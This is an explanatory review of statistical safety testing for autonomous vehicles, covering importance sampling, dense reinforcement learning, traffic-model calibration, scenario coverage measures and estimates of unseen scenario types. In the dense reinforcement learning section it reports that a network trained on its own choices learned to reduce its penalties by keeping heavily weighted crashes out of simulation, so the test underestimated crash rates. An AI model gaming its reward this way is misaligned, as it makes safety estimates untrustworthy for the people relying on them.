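A simulator that copies traffic faithfully also copies the rarity of crashes. Suppose a vehicle crashes once in a million drives, so that p = 0.000001. In n drives it will crash about np times, and chance makes that number vary with a standard deviation of about √(np). To be 95% confident of an estimate within 30%, 1.96 standard deviations must equal 30% of np:

1.96 × √(np) = 0.3 × np, so np = (1.96 / 0.3)² ≈ 43, and n ≈ 43 million drives.

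The mileage argument therefore applies to simulators too, although simulated miles are faster to drive, by an amount that depends on the driving software. Feng, Yan and colleagues (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021) put the time for 43.9 million short drives by a very simple driving model at about 19 hours on 500 processor cores. Real driving software is much slower. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026) needed 936 hours for about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track. At that pace, 43 million laps would take 1,300 years, and all of them might have to be repeated for a new version of the software.

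*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the underlying problem. Driving involves so many combinations of variables, and so few of them are dangerous, that most data contain almost no information about danger. This makes both training and testing harder, and the problem gets worse as vehicles improve, because safer vehicles produce fewer failures to learn from. In perception, common examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data work only up to about a thousand to one. Liu and Feng suggest better use of the rare data, models that generalise from less experience (people learn to drive in under a hundred hours), and measures that prevent dangerous situations, such as roadside sensors. The group's testing method is an attempt to use the rare data better.

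### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then counts each resulting crash as a fraction of a crash. That fraction, called the weight, is the probability of the behaviour in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one drive out of 100,000, and the vehicle under test hits the other car in one out of ten of these drives. It then crashes in one drive out of a million. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 simulated drives.

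| | Faithful traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with a dangerous cut-in | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 0.01 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

With faithful traffic, 10,000 drives would almost certainly produce no crash and therefore no useful estimate. With dangerous traffic, about 4,200 drives are enough to come within 30%, instead of 43 million. In general,

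crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive's traffic in the real world, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulator.

If the simulator can produce every kind of crash that real traffic can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. A single run can still give a misleading estimate. Suppose the vehicle also hits a merging lorry once in a million drives, which raises its true crash rate to two in a million, and the simulator does not make that situation more common. There is a 99.6% chance that 4,200 drives will include no such crash, in which case the tester will report a rate of about one in a million with a narrow margin of error.

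Long drives cause another problem, because the weights multiply. A mile of the group's simulated motorway contained about 381 decisions by nearby drivers. If the simulator changed all of them slightly, so that each contributed a factor of 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance, the variation in the products would require about 44 times as many drives. Over ten miles, it would require about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as many. Feng and colleagues therefore change only about 6.5 decisions per mile and leave the rest natural. With the same factors, the number of drives needed over ten miles would less than double.

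### Choosing which car misbehaves, and when

The 2021 method starts with a model of ordinary drivers, which the group calls the naturalistic driving environment. The group built it from recordings made by instrumented cars in Michigan, using only daylight driving on dry motorways. These recordings contain 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. Once a second, each simulated car draws one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to +2 m/s². The probability of each action is how often recorded drivers took it at similar speeds and distances.

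The program then looks for a car worth interfering with. For every action open to every nearby car, it multiplies the probability that a real driver would take the action by the chance that the action would lead to a crash with the vehicle under test. The product is the action's criticality. With invented numbers:

| Possible action | Probability in real traffic | Chance of a crash if it happens | Criticality |
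|---|---|---|---|
| Car A cuts in | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Car B, ahead, brakes hard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Car C stays in its lane | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Car A has the highest total, so only car A departs from natural behaviour at this moment. The program mixes car A's natural probabilities with probabilities proportional to criticality. In an even mixture, car A cuts in with a probability of 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005. If it does, the drive's weight is multiplied by 0.001 / 0.5005, or about 0.002. If it stays in its lane, the weight doubles. If no car could cause a crash, all of them behave naturally. Changing the behaviour of only one car at a time is a reasonable simplification, since crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries in American motor vehicle crashes in 2018.

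The chance of a crash depends on the vehicle under test, whose software an outside tester may not be able to inspect. The group therefore uses a stand-in for the vehicle, built from standard models of how people follow cars and change lanes. A poor stand-in wastes drives on harmless situations but does not bias the estimate, because the mixture gives some probability to everything a natural driver might do. A poor stand-in also makes the lorry problem more likely, because the program may miss situations that the real system handles badly.

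Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles on 400-metre drives. One followed standard driving models and crashed about once every 513,000 miles, close to the human rate on motorways. The other had learned by trial and error and crashed once every 1.54 million miles. The new method's estimates agreed with those from plain simulation but needed about 500 times fewer drives for the first vehicle and 6,000 times fewer for the second.

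### Dense reinforcement learning

In the 2021 method, the tester fixes the mixture in advance. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose a new mixture at each dangerous moment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Each crash brings a penalty that grows with its weight. A heavy weight means the simulator has made that crash too rare, and a few heavily weighted crashes make an estimate unreliable.

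Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because of the curse of rarity. Almost nothing that happens in a drive affects whether it ends in a crash, so random noise hides the useful training signal. Dense reinforcement learning removes every moment at which no action by another car would noticeably change the risk, and joins the rest together. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the vehicle under test to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind changed lanes and hit it. Removing the 28 uneventful steps in between lets the network connect the cut-in directly with the crash.

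Feng and colleagues prove that discarding data in this way leaves the average training update unchanged while reducing its variance. In a comparison on a three-lane motorway, the dense method discarded 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data did not.

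The network was trained on drives in which the dangerous action always had a probability of 1%, whatever the network would have chosen. When the group trained it on its own choices instead, the test underestimated the crash rate. A network can reduce its penalties by keeping the crashes that incur them out of the simulation. This is the same problem as with the lorry, except that here the network learns it in training.

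The table gives the number of drives needed for an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence. In plain simulation, about 30 crashes would be enough for this. At 95% confidence, the number of drives would be about 40% higher.

| Test | Plain simulation | Dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
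| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane motorway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in realistic simulated traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times faster. Most of this roughly tenfold difference arose because the crashes had unequal weights.

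### A real car among simulated ones

For the last two rows, the group used a real Lincoln MKZ, driven by the open-source system Autoware, on test tracks with no other traffic. A simulator created the surrounding cars and sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio, with a delay of about 33 milliseconds, while the Lincoln sent back its own position. The Lincoln braked and steered in response to the simulated cars, and collisions with them caused no damage.

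The speed-up of more than 100,000 needs qualifying because the track tests used simplified traffic. At the rate achieved on the simulated motorways, the tests would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues replaced the traffic model learned from recordings with a simpler one. The experiment shows that the equipment works and that the estimates stabilise after little more than a hundred laps. But the crash rates refer to the simplified traffic, and the fairest figure for the method's speed-up is about 1,000 to 2,000. The experiment also did not test perception, because the car received the other vehicles' positions directly.

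### A wrong probability gives a wrong crash rate

Every weight includes the behaviour model's estimate of the probability of a dangerous action in real traffic. If real drivers make the dangerous cut-in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. More simulation will narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate without revealing the mistake.

Such small probabilities are hard to estimate from recordings. If drivers do something in one lane change out of 100,000, a collection of 14,000 lane changes has an 87% chance of containing no example. A model based on simple frequencies then assigns the action a probability of zero, so it never happens in the simulator, however adversarial the traffic. The 2021 model's limit of −4 m/s² likewise excludes a car ahead braking harder than 5 m/s², which Ramdhan and colleagues used as an example of an edge case.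 Sarkar and Czarnecki had already pointed out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) that the available data often contain only typical behaviour. They estimated the probabilities of rare events from a theory of how people make imperfect decisions.

More flexible models can err in the other direction, by producing too many crashes. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Such a network reproduces ordinary driving well, but its training data contain so few dangerous moments that its simulated drivers crash unrealistically often. The group added a program that detects impending conflicts and usually corrects the drivers' paths, but with a certain probability lets the dangerous behaviour go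 ahead. They set that probability so that the number and types of crashes match real records, which for this roundabout include videos and police reports.

The group's latest version also takes its frequencies from crash statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. This can lead the driver to cut in carelessly, run a red light or fail to give way. A program then adjusts the probabilities of different errors, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. After these adjustments, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

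The calibration was designed to produce that agreement, so it is weak evidence that the individual probabilities are right. Suppose the model makes dangerous cut-ins twice as common as they really are, but makes the drivers behind half as likely to crash when one happens. The number of crashes between human drivers would be correct, but an automated vehicle would meet twice as many dangerous cut-ins as it should, and its estimated crash rate from cut-ins would be double the true rate. Checking the frequency of near misses as well as crashes would expose this error, and Yan and colleagues did compare near misses at their roundabout.

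### What the 2026 test found in Autoware

Liu and colleagues used the calibrated traffic to test Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's urban test track. They combined the crash-rate estimate with a driving test that covers 14 skills. For the cut-in skill, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from an Argoverse 2 dataset and used the recorded drivers' braking to grade possible tests by difficulty. A medium-risk test, for example, requires braking that only 1% to 10% of the recorded drivers exceeded. They excluded trivial cases and cases in which no vehicle could avoid a crash.

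Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It survived all 36 cut-in tests, each run three times, but reacted more cautiously than normal in 81% of runs. When pedestrians crossed the road away from a crossing, it hit them in 79% of runs. Over whole laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers.

Autoware crashed so often, once every 330 miles, that testing it hardly requires importance sampling. Plain simulation would produce the necessary 43 crashes in about 14,000 miles. The method's advantage grows as a system approaches human safety. Autoware's crash rate is also of little use for judging robotaxis that already carry passengers. The test again bypassed perception, so the full system could do even worse.

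The continuous traffic did reveal faults that short scenarios might have missed. At one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a path around a car that had edged in, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The developers fixed this after the group reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. On the roundabouts, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were in its path.

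The group also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a physical track, where robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten tests, which covered two skills. Outsiders can therefore run such tests without access to the car's software, but ten successes are far too few to estimate a crash rate. Two other papers cite the group's earlier methods: *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), on generating crashes using real crash data, and *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), on adversarial tests that consider who is responsible.

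### Searches that only seek failures

Many testing programs search for crashes without tracking how likely they are. Feng and colleagues used such a program to compare dense learning with ordinary reinforcement learning. The network controlled the eight nearest cars and received 20 points for each crash and nothing otherwise. In one of its solutions, three cars surrounded the vehicle under test and left it nowhere to go. Real drivers may never do this, but the reward did not depend on how plausible the crash was.

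*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) kept the search closer to reality by starting from reconstructed crashes in a Chinese database. An algorithm varied the details of typical scenarios to find versions that Baidu's Apollo driving system handled badly. It found 97% of the crash scenarios and 92% of the near-crash scenarios, many more than random testing did. These percentages measure how thoroughly the algorithm searched the given scenarios, not how often Apollo would crash in traffic.

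That may not matter to an engineer looking for faults. A search that finds 500 crashes in an afternoon is useful if several share a cause that somebody can fix. But a regulator cannot compare two vehicles by the number of crashes such searches find, because a longer or better-designed search finds more.

Listing failures also requires a definition of failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light, without further consequences, to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it. Whether this was correct depends on how much danger it caused and which exceptions the rules allow. The paper therefore estimates the probability that a measure such as the lowest TTC would fall below a safe limit in standard traffic, rather than judging whether the car acted correctly. The Michigan method similarly estimates the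 probability of a crash.

### Test scenarios from crash records

Crash records are another source of dangerous situations, and using them avoids a search through hours of uneventful driving. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses the reports of automated-vehicle crashes that companies must submit to NHTSA. Each report has standard fields, such as road type and what each vehicle was doing, and a written account of the crash.

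They started with 2,295 crashes and removed those with a redacted account, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles had been going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these. The two filters removed nine-tenths of the records, including any crash in which a vehicle was reversing or changing lanes. Of the 235, 214 happened at junctions and only 9 in work zones. The most common combination, with 104 crashes, was both vehicles going straight through a junction with no work zone.

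Parashar and Fan used k-means to sort the crashes into 20 clusters, based on the standard fields and a numerical summary of each written account. They then generated one scenario per cluster to include rare kinds of crash as well as common ones. The clusters represented 11 of the 14 combinations of road, movements and work zone in the data. A language model, GPT-5.2, generated each scenario in three steps. It rewrote the account to suit the simulator, converted it into speeds, positions and movements, and adjusted these to bring the vehicles closer together.

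The vehicle under test followed a standard car-following rule rather than modern driving software. Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road type, movements and work-zone field of their cluster. Four led to a collision at once, and in 14 of the other 16 the adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles. All four collisions were in scenarios with a work zone, although one of those scenarios should not have included one. The vehicle responded well to vehicles ahead but often hit traffic cones. Clustering made work zones more common in the tests, since a random sample of 20 from the 235 crashes would probably have included only one or none.

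The scenarios are less faithful to the records than the title suggests. Crashes in which a car hit the automated vehicle from behind are common but reveal little about the automated vehicle's own driving, so the language model could substitute a plausible alternative. The model generated a fictional crash for one cluster because the written accounts contained no useful details. This is acceptable for finding faults, but a failure in simulation need not correspond to anything that happened on a road.

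The records alone are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because they do not include the number of times vehicles passed each other safely. In 104 of the 235 crashes, two vehicles were going straight through a junction, which may mean that this situation is dangerous or only that it is common.

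## How much the collected scenarios cover: TNO's measures on German motorways

A collection of scenarios can lack a situation because nobody recorded it, or because it was recorded but the extraction program has no category for it. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) therefore distinguish between two types of coverage for collections built from driving data. Type I coverage is how well the scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, and type II coverage is how well they cover everything relevant in the recordings. High type II coverage doesn't guarantee high type I coverage, because a database made from a week of dry weather could account for every second of that week and still contain no rain.

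### Four ways to count

The tag measure addresses the ODD question, using tags that come from the description of the ODD, such as "rain". The tester wants at least n examples of every pairing of a tag with a scenario category, and the measure is the share of those examples that the collection contains:

tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over all pairings. Suppose a small collection has two categories and two tags.

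| | Cut-in | Leading vehicle slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Truck nearby | 3 | 5 |
| Rain | 1 | 0 |

If the tester requires one example of each pairing, the collection has three of the four, so coverage is 75%. If the tester requires two of each, the collection has 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5 of the 8 examples, or 62.5%. Surplus examples don't count, so recording more cut-ins near trucks would not change either figure.

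The other three measures compare the scenarios with the recordings. Time coverage is

time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of recorded moments),

where M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t. With n = 1, this is the share of moments that fall within at least one scenario. A higher n makes sense in a database such as StreetWise, where scenarios can overlap.

Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users that take part in at least one scenario. The tester decides which road users are relevant, for example all those that come within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. If A is the set of relevant road users and B is the set of all road users that take part in at least one scenario, actor coverage is |A ∩ B| / |A|.

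A car counts towards actor coverage even if it takes part in a scenario for one second and then drives beside the ego vehicle for another twenty without belonging to any. Actor-over-time coverage corrects this:

actor-over-time coverage = (1/|A|) Σₐ (1/|Tₐ|) Σₜ min(1, K(a, t)),

where Tₐ is the set of moments at which road user a is relevant and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include a at moment t. Suppose one car is near the ego vehicle for ten seconds and takes part in a scenario for five of them, while a second car takes part the whole time it is near. Actor coverage is 100%, but actor-over-time coverage is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 75%.

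### Ten categories on highD

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, which contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six motorway sites. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, assumed it could see 100 metres around it, and left out vehicles with very short tracks. This produced 109,986 recordings. They then searched the recordings for 10 scenario categories, using a tag-based program like the one TNO had used for cut-ins, and found over 200,000 examples.

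The examples are spread very unevenly across scenario types. In 102,308 of them, the ego vehicle follows a vehicle that keeps a steady speed, while only 819 have it merging between two other vehicles. The total also overstates the variety, because the same overtaking manoeuvre can be counted twice, once from each vehicle's point of view. The program found 38,147 scenarios in which the ego vehicle overtakes and 40,307 in which another vehicle overtakes it, and many of these are probably the same events.

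The group measured tag coverage with 18 tags for the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles. Each of the 180 pairings of tag and category had at least 10 examples, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine pairings fell short, and the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%. Most of the shortages were in scenarios where the ego vehicle changes lane while another vehicle is alongside or also changing lane.

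These high scores depend on the choice of tags, which describe things that highD records. If the ODD also included rain and the recordings contained none, a nineteenth tag for rain would have a count of zero in all ten categories, but coverage for n = 10 would fall only to 18/19, or 94.7%.

The tags also apply to any surrounding vehicle, so a cut-in gets the tag "truck" if there is a truck anywhere nearby, even if a different vehicle cut in. The 2,273 cut-ins with this tag therefore don't show how often a truck cut in, which a tester would probably want to know.

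Time coverage was about 75% for n = 1. Actor coverage depended on which vehicles counted as relevant. The group counted a vehicle as covered only if it was a main actor, one that the scenario category requires, such as the car that cuts in. Coverage was 100% for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. It was slightly lower when the limit was extended to 15 metres, because in a traffic jam the vehicle in front of the leading vehicle can be that close, and it isn't a main actor in any category.

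Coverage fell substantially when the group included vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which usually count only if they overtake the ego vehicle or it overtakes them. It fell further with vehicles two lanes away, which are never main actors, and with vehicles behind the ego vehicle, which few of the categories involve. Actor-over-time coverage was nearly the same as actor coverage for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and generally slightly lower for the rest.

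These gaps are more useful than the percentages. A vehicle two places ahead may brake and set off a chain of braking, and a vehicle close behind limits how hard the ego vehicle can safely brake. An engineer who examined the vehicles that no scenario covers would find good reasons to add categories for both.

### Full coverage without a new recording

In the remaining 25% of moments, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise time coverage to 100%. This would not change the recordings, and it would group an empty road with one where a lorry is close behind the ego vehicle and a motorcycle is alongside.

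They give an even simpler example in which two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment of every drive without describing what any other vehicle did. Detection errors also distort the figure. False detections raise coverage and missed scenarios lower it, so a program with loose thresholds could score higher than an accurate one.

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 review by De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, sorts such measures by whether they give a percentage and whether 100% is achievable in practice. Miles driven don't give a percentage, because there is no maximum. All four TNO measures meet both criteria. A 2023 measure by Glasmacher and others gives a percentage but reaches 100% only with infinite data. It represents each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid in a space of parameters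 such as speed and deceleration, then divides the volume that the ellipsoids fill by an estimate of the volume they could ever fill.

A coverage measure that can reach 100% is convenient for an approval authority, which needs to decide when a manufacturer has done enough. But the measure can reach 100% only because someone fixed the list of tags, categories or relevant road users in advance, so the percentage means little without that list.

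### Whether the list of categories is complete

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, treat the quality of the list of categories as a separate question. They define coverage as a percentage and completeness as a yes-or-no property. A set of categories is sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations.

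They argue for completeness by breaking the claim into smaller ones and trying to refute each. One of these is that their "base scenarios" cover every elementary relation between the ego vehicle and one other object. To refute it, they searched inD, a drone dataset with 13,499 tracks from four urban junctions, for moments that fitted none of the base scenarios. The program found 59,253 instances of base scenarios and no second without one.

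This is the same test as time coverage, but with a stricter rule about categories. Each category must state what something is, not what it isn't, because a class such as "non-vehicles" would include anything unknown. The rule excludes "no leading vehicle" but still allows a category as broad as "driving on motorway", so somebody still has to judge whether the categories are detailed enough.

The argument also assumes that the system reacts only to how other road users move. It leaves out perception, so a pedestrian in a costume or a camera blinded by low sun is not a counterexample. Glasmacher and colleagues add that a complete list may become incomplete, because new types of road user or road layouts can appear. They recommend regularly comparing the list with traffic.

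In the TNO papers, "completeness" concerns missing details, such as a vehicle that the sensors failed to track. Such a vehicle cannot lower actor coverage, because the program has no record of it. Other researchers use the word differently. The 2025 review found that completeness was the least discussed of the six kinds of scenario measure it examined, and that no definition was generally accepted.

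### Situations that nobody has recorded

The tests described so far can detect a missing situation only if it has been recorded or listed. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use statistics to estimate whether a type of scenario could exist without having been recorded or listed. They treat the search as a coupon collector's problem, a probability question about how many random draws it takes to complete a set, such as a collection of football stickers.

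Suppose there are 100 equally common types. When k of them are still missing, the chance that the next scenario is a new type is k/100, so the average wait is 100/k scenarios. Adding up the waits gives

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 scenarios.

Finding the first 90 types takes about 226 scenarios, and finding the last 10 takes about 293 more. Real types are not equally common, and this affects how many scenarios are needed much more than the number of types does. A type that makes up one scenario in a million takes a million scenarios to appear on average, and there is a 37% chance that it still hasn't appeared by then.

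Hauer and colleagues start with the frequencies of the known scenario types and add a hypothetical type whose frequency the tester chooses. A simulation then draws scenarios at random until every type, including the hypothetical one, has appeared. Repeating this many times shows how many scenarios are enough in 95% or 99% of runs. If the real collection is larger than that and contains no unknown type, the tester can conclude that a type of that frequency probably doesn't exist. The table gives their results for an invented motorway dataset with 45 known types.

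| Frequency of the hypothetical type | Scenarios needed for 95% | Scenarios needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 46,561 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 512,982 |

The 50,000 scenarios in the invented dataset are enough to be 99% sure that no unseen type makes up one scenario in 10,000 or more, but far too few to rule out a type that makes up one in 100,000.

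When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation is hardly necessary, because the answer is close to ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), where C is the confidence and p is the frequency of the hypothetical type. Kalra and Paddock used the same formula for deaths per mile. It gives 2,994, 29,956 and 299,572 for the 95% column, so the last row of the table is about 11% too high, and the paper does not explain why. Very rare scenario types therefore present the same mileage problem as fatal crashes, and testers can avoid it only by accepting that they will miss those types.

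A scenario type that accounts for one in 10,000 scenarios isn't very rare for a fleet. If a car encounters a new scenario every 20 seconds, it would encounter this type about once every 56 hours of driving. A thousand cars each driving ten hours a day would together encounter it about 180 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the traffic in which the system will drive. Scenarios from the same traffic jam are not independent, so 100,000 scenarios from six stretches of motorway contain less information than 100,000 from all over the country. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Glasmacher and colleagues observed another sign of completeness in inD, where the number of different base scenarios levels off as the recordings accumulate. This too needs caution, because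 it may only mean that few new base scenarios remain to be found at the four junctions in inD.

### Finer categories need more data

Roßberg and colleagues applied the coupon collector method to the categories that their neural network had learned from highD. For a hypothetical type that makes up one scenario in 1,000, 95% confidence required 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their 9,841 training scenarios were more than enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128, so whether the recordings count as complete depends on how finely they are divided.

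They see this as contradicting Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of known types made little difference. The two results are compatible, because the number of scenarios needed depends on the rarest type. The jump to nearly 30,000 is about what we would expect if one of the 128 categories had only one example among the training scenarios. Hauer and colleagues saw the same effect in an invented city dataset, where many rare types raised the number of scenarios needed from about 3,000 to 46,007.

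The highD figures are rough because the group ran the simulation only 100,000 times, when the intended precision would have required trillions of runs. The category frequencies also differ from those of real traffic, because the group had balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common.

### Estimating the missing share

Ruling out one type at a time can be misleading, because many very rare types may together make up a considerable share of traffic. Suppose 1,000 types each account for one scenario in 100,000, and so together for 1% of all scenarios. After 50,000 scenarios, about 607 of the types will not have appeared, so roughly one new scenario in 165 will still be of an unseen type.

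Good–Turing estimation, a method from the 1950s, can detect this. It estimates the probability that the next scenario will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of scenarios. In the example, about 303 of the rare types will have appeared once, so the estimate is 303 / 50,000 = 0.6%, which is correct. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the idea to machine-learning systems in general, also mentions Chao's estimator for the number of missing types, which is the square of the number of types seen once divided by twice the number seen twice. About 76 types will have appeared twice, so the estimate is 303² / (2 × 76), or about 604. It is this accurate only because the invented types are equally rare. In general, it is a lower bound.

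Both estimates are easy to calculate from any labelled collection, and they are more informative than a coverage percentage because they estimate what is missing. But they have the same weakness as time coverage. If a tester merges the rare types into a few broad ones, hardly any type will have appeared only once, and the estimated missing share will drop to almost nothing. *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore treats the definition of the types as a key step. It also extends the estimate to include conditions that have appeared, but too few times.

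Another problem is that a tester who recalculates the estimate every evening and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop after a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the rate of new kinds of failure that remains valid however often the tester checks it. For each possible rate, say 1%, their program keeps a running score that rises slightly after each test without a new kind of failure and falls sharply after each test with one. When the score gets high enough, the program rules that rate out.

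Li and colleagues tested this on invented data and on records of AI coding agents, not on driving. The method also counts kinds of failure, so the result applies to one version of one system and not to traffic as a whole. That is arguably closer to what an assessor needs, since a new kind of traffic situation is harmless if the vehicle handles it well. The tests have to be drawn at random from the conditions of use, or the tester has to correct for a known difference between the two. A collection chosen for its dangerous scenarios therefore needs such a correction.

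Somebody must still decide how small the missing share has to be. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), reaching a satisfactory level could also be too expensive if dangerous triggering events are spread over very many rare kinds, even when every known hazard has a remedy.

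### Conditions that multiply

Even a complete list of conditions doesn't show how they combine. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that experts cannot work through all the combinations themselves. If an ODD has ten conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, and each has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. Yet five tests can include every value of every condition, if the first test uses the first value of each, the second test uses the second value, and so on.

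| What the tester counts | Number to cover | Share that the five tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 20% |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | 4% |
| Full combinations | 9,765,625 | 0.00005% |

After these five tests, a tester could truthfully report that "all ODD conditions are 100% covered" even if heavy rain had been tested only in daylight and never at night. Some combinations of conditions are impossible and many are probably harmless, but the single-value figure cannot show which of the others matter.

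TNO's tag measure goes one step further by pairing each tag with each category, but it doesn't pair tags with one another. A collection can therefore have ten cut-ins in rain and ten at night without having any on a rainy night. The 18 tags and 10 categories of the highD experiment give 180 pairings to cover. Counting every pair of tags within each category would raise this to 1,530, and counting every triple would raise it to 8,160.

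Each test in the invented ODD includes 45 pairs of values, so a well-chosen set can cover all 1,125 pairs with relatively few tests, though it needs at least 25. Software testers call such a set a covering array. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses covering arrays for combinations of two or three influential conditions, and adds tests at the limits of each range. This is a sensible compromise if most failures depend on only two or three conditions. The tests can still miss a failure that requires four at once, such as low sun, a wet road, a parked van and a cyclist.

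Another approach is to include pairs in the overall score. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging simulated tests, calculates

coverage = α × (weighted average for single conditions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs),

where α sets the balance between the two. For the five tests above, α = 0.5 would give 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%, if all pairs were included. The result is more realistic than 100%, but the two figures are more useful separately, because a collection that had 60% of both would need different additions.

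Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe each traffic scene as a graph with road users as nodes and search it for 18 small patterns, such as a car following another with a third alongside. Across 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2 and 2,050 from the CARLA simulator, the patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes. This is similar to TNO's actor coverage. A plausible list of patterns can leave out much of the traffic, in this case 38% of the nodes.

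They also compared how often patterns occurred together. Following and overtaking appeared together in 15.2% of the Argoverse scenes but only 1.8% of the simulated ones. It is unclear how they counted this pair, since overtaking isn't among the 18 patterns they list. But single patterns show a similar gap. For instance, a car pulling out from behind another at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. A yes-or-no measure would count that pattern as fully covered in both collections.

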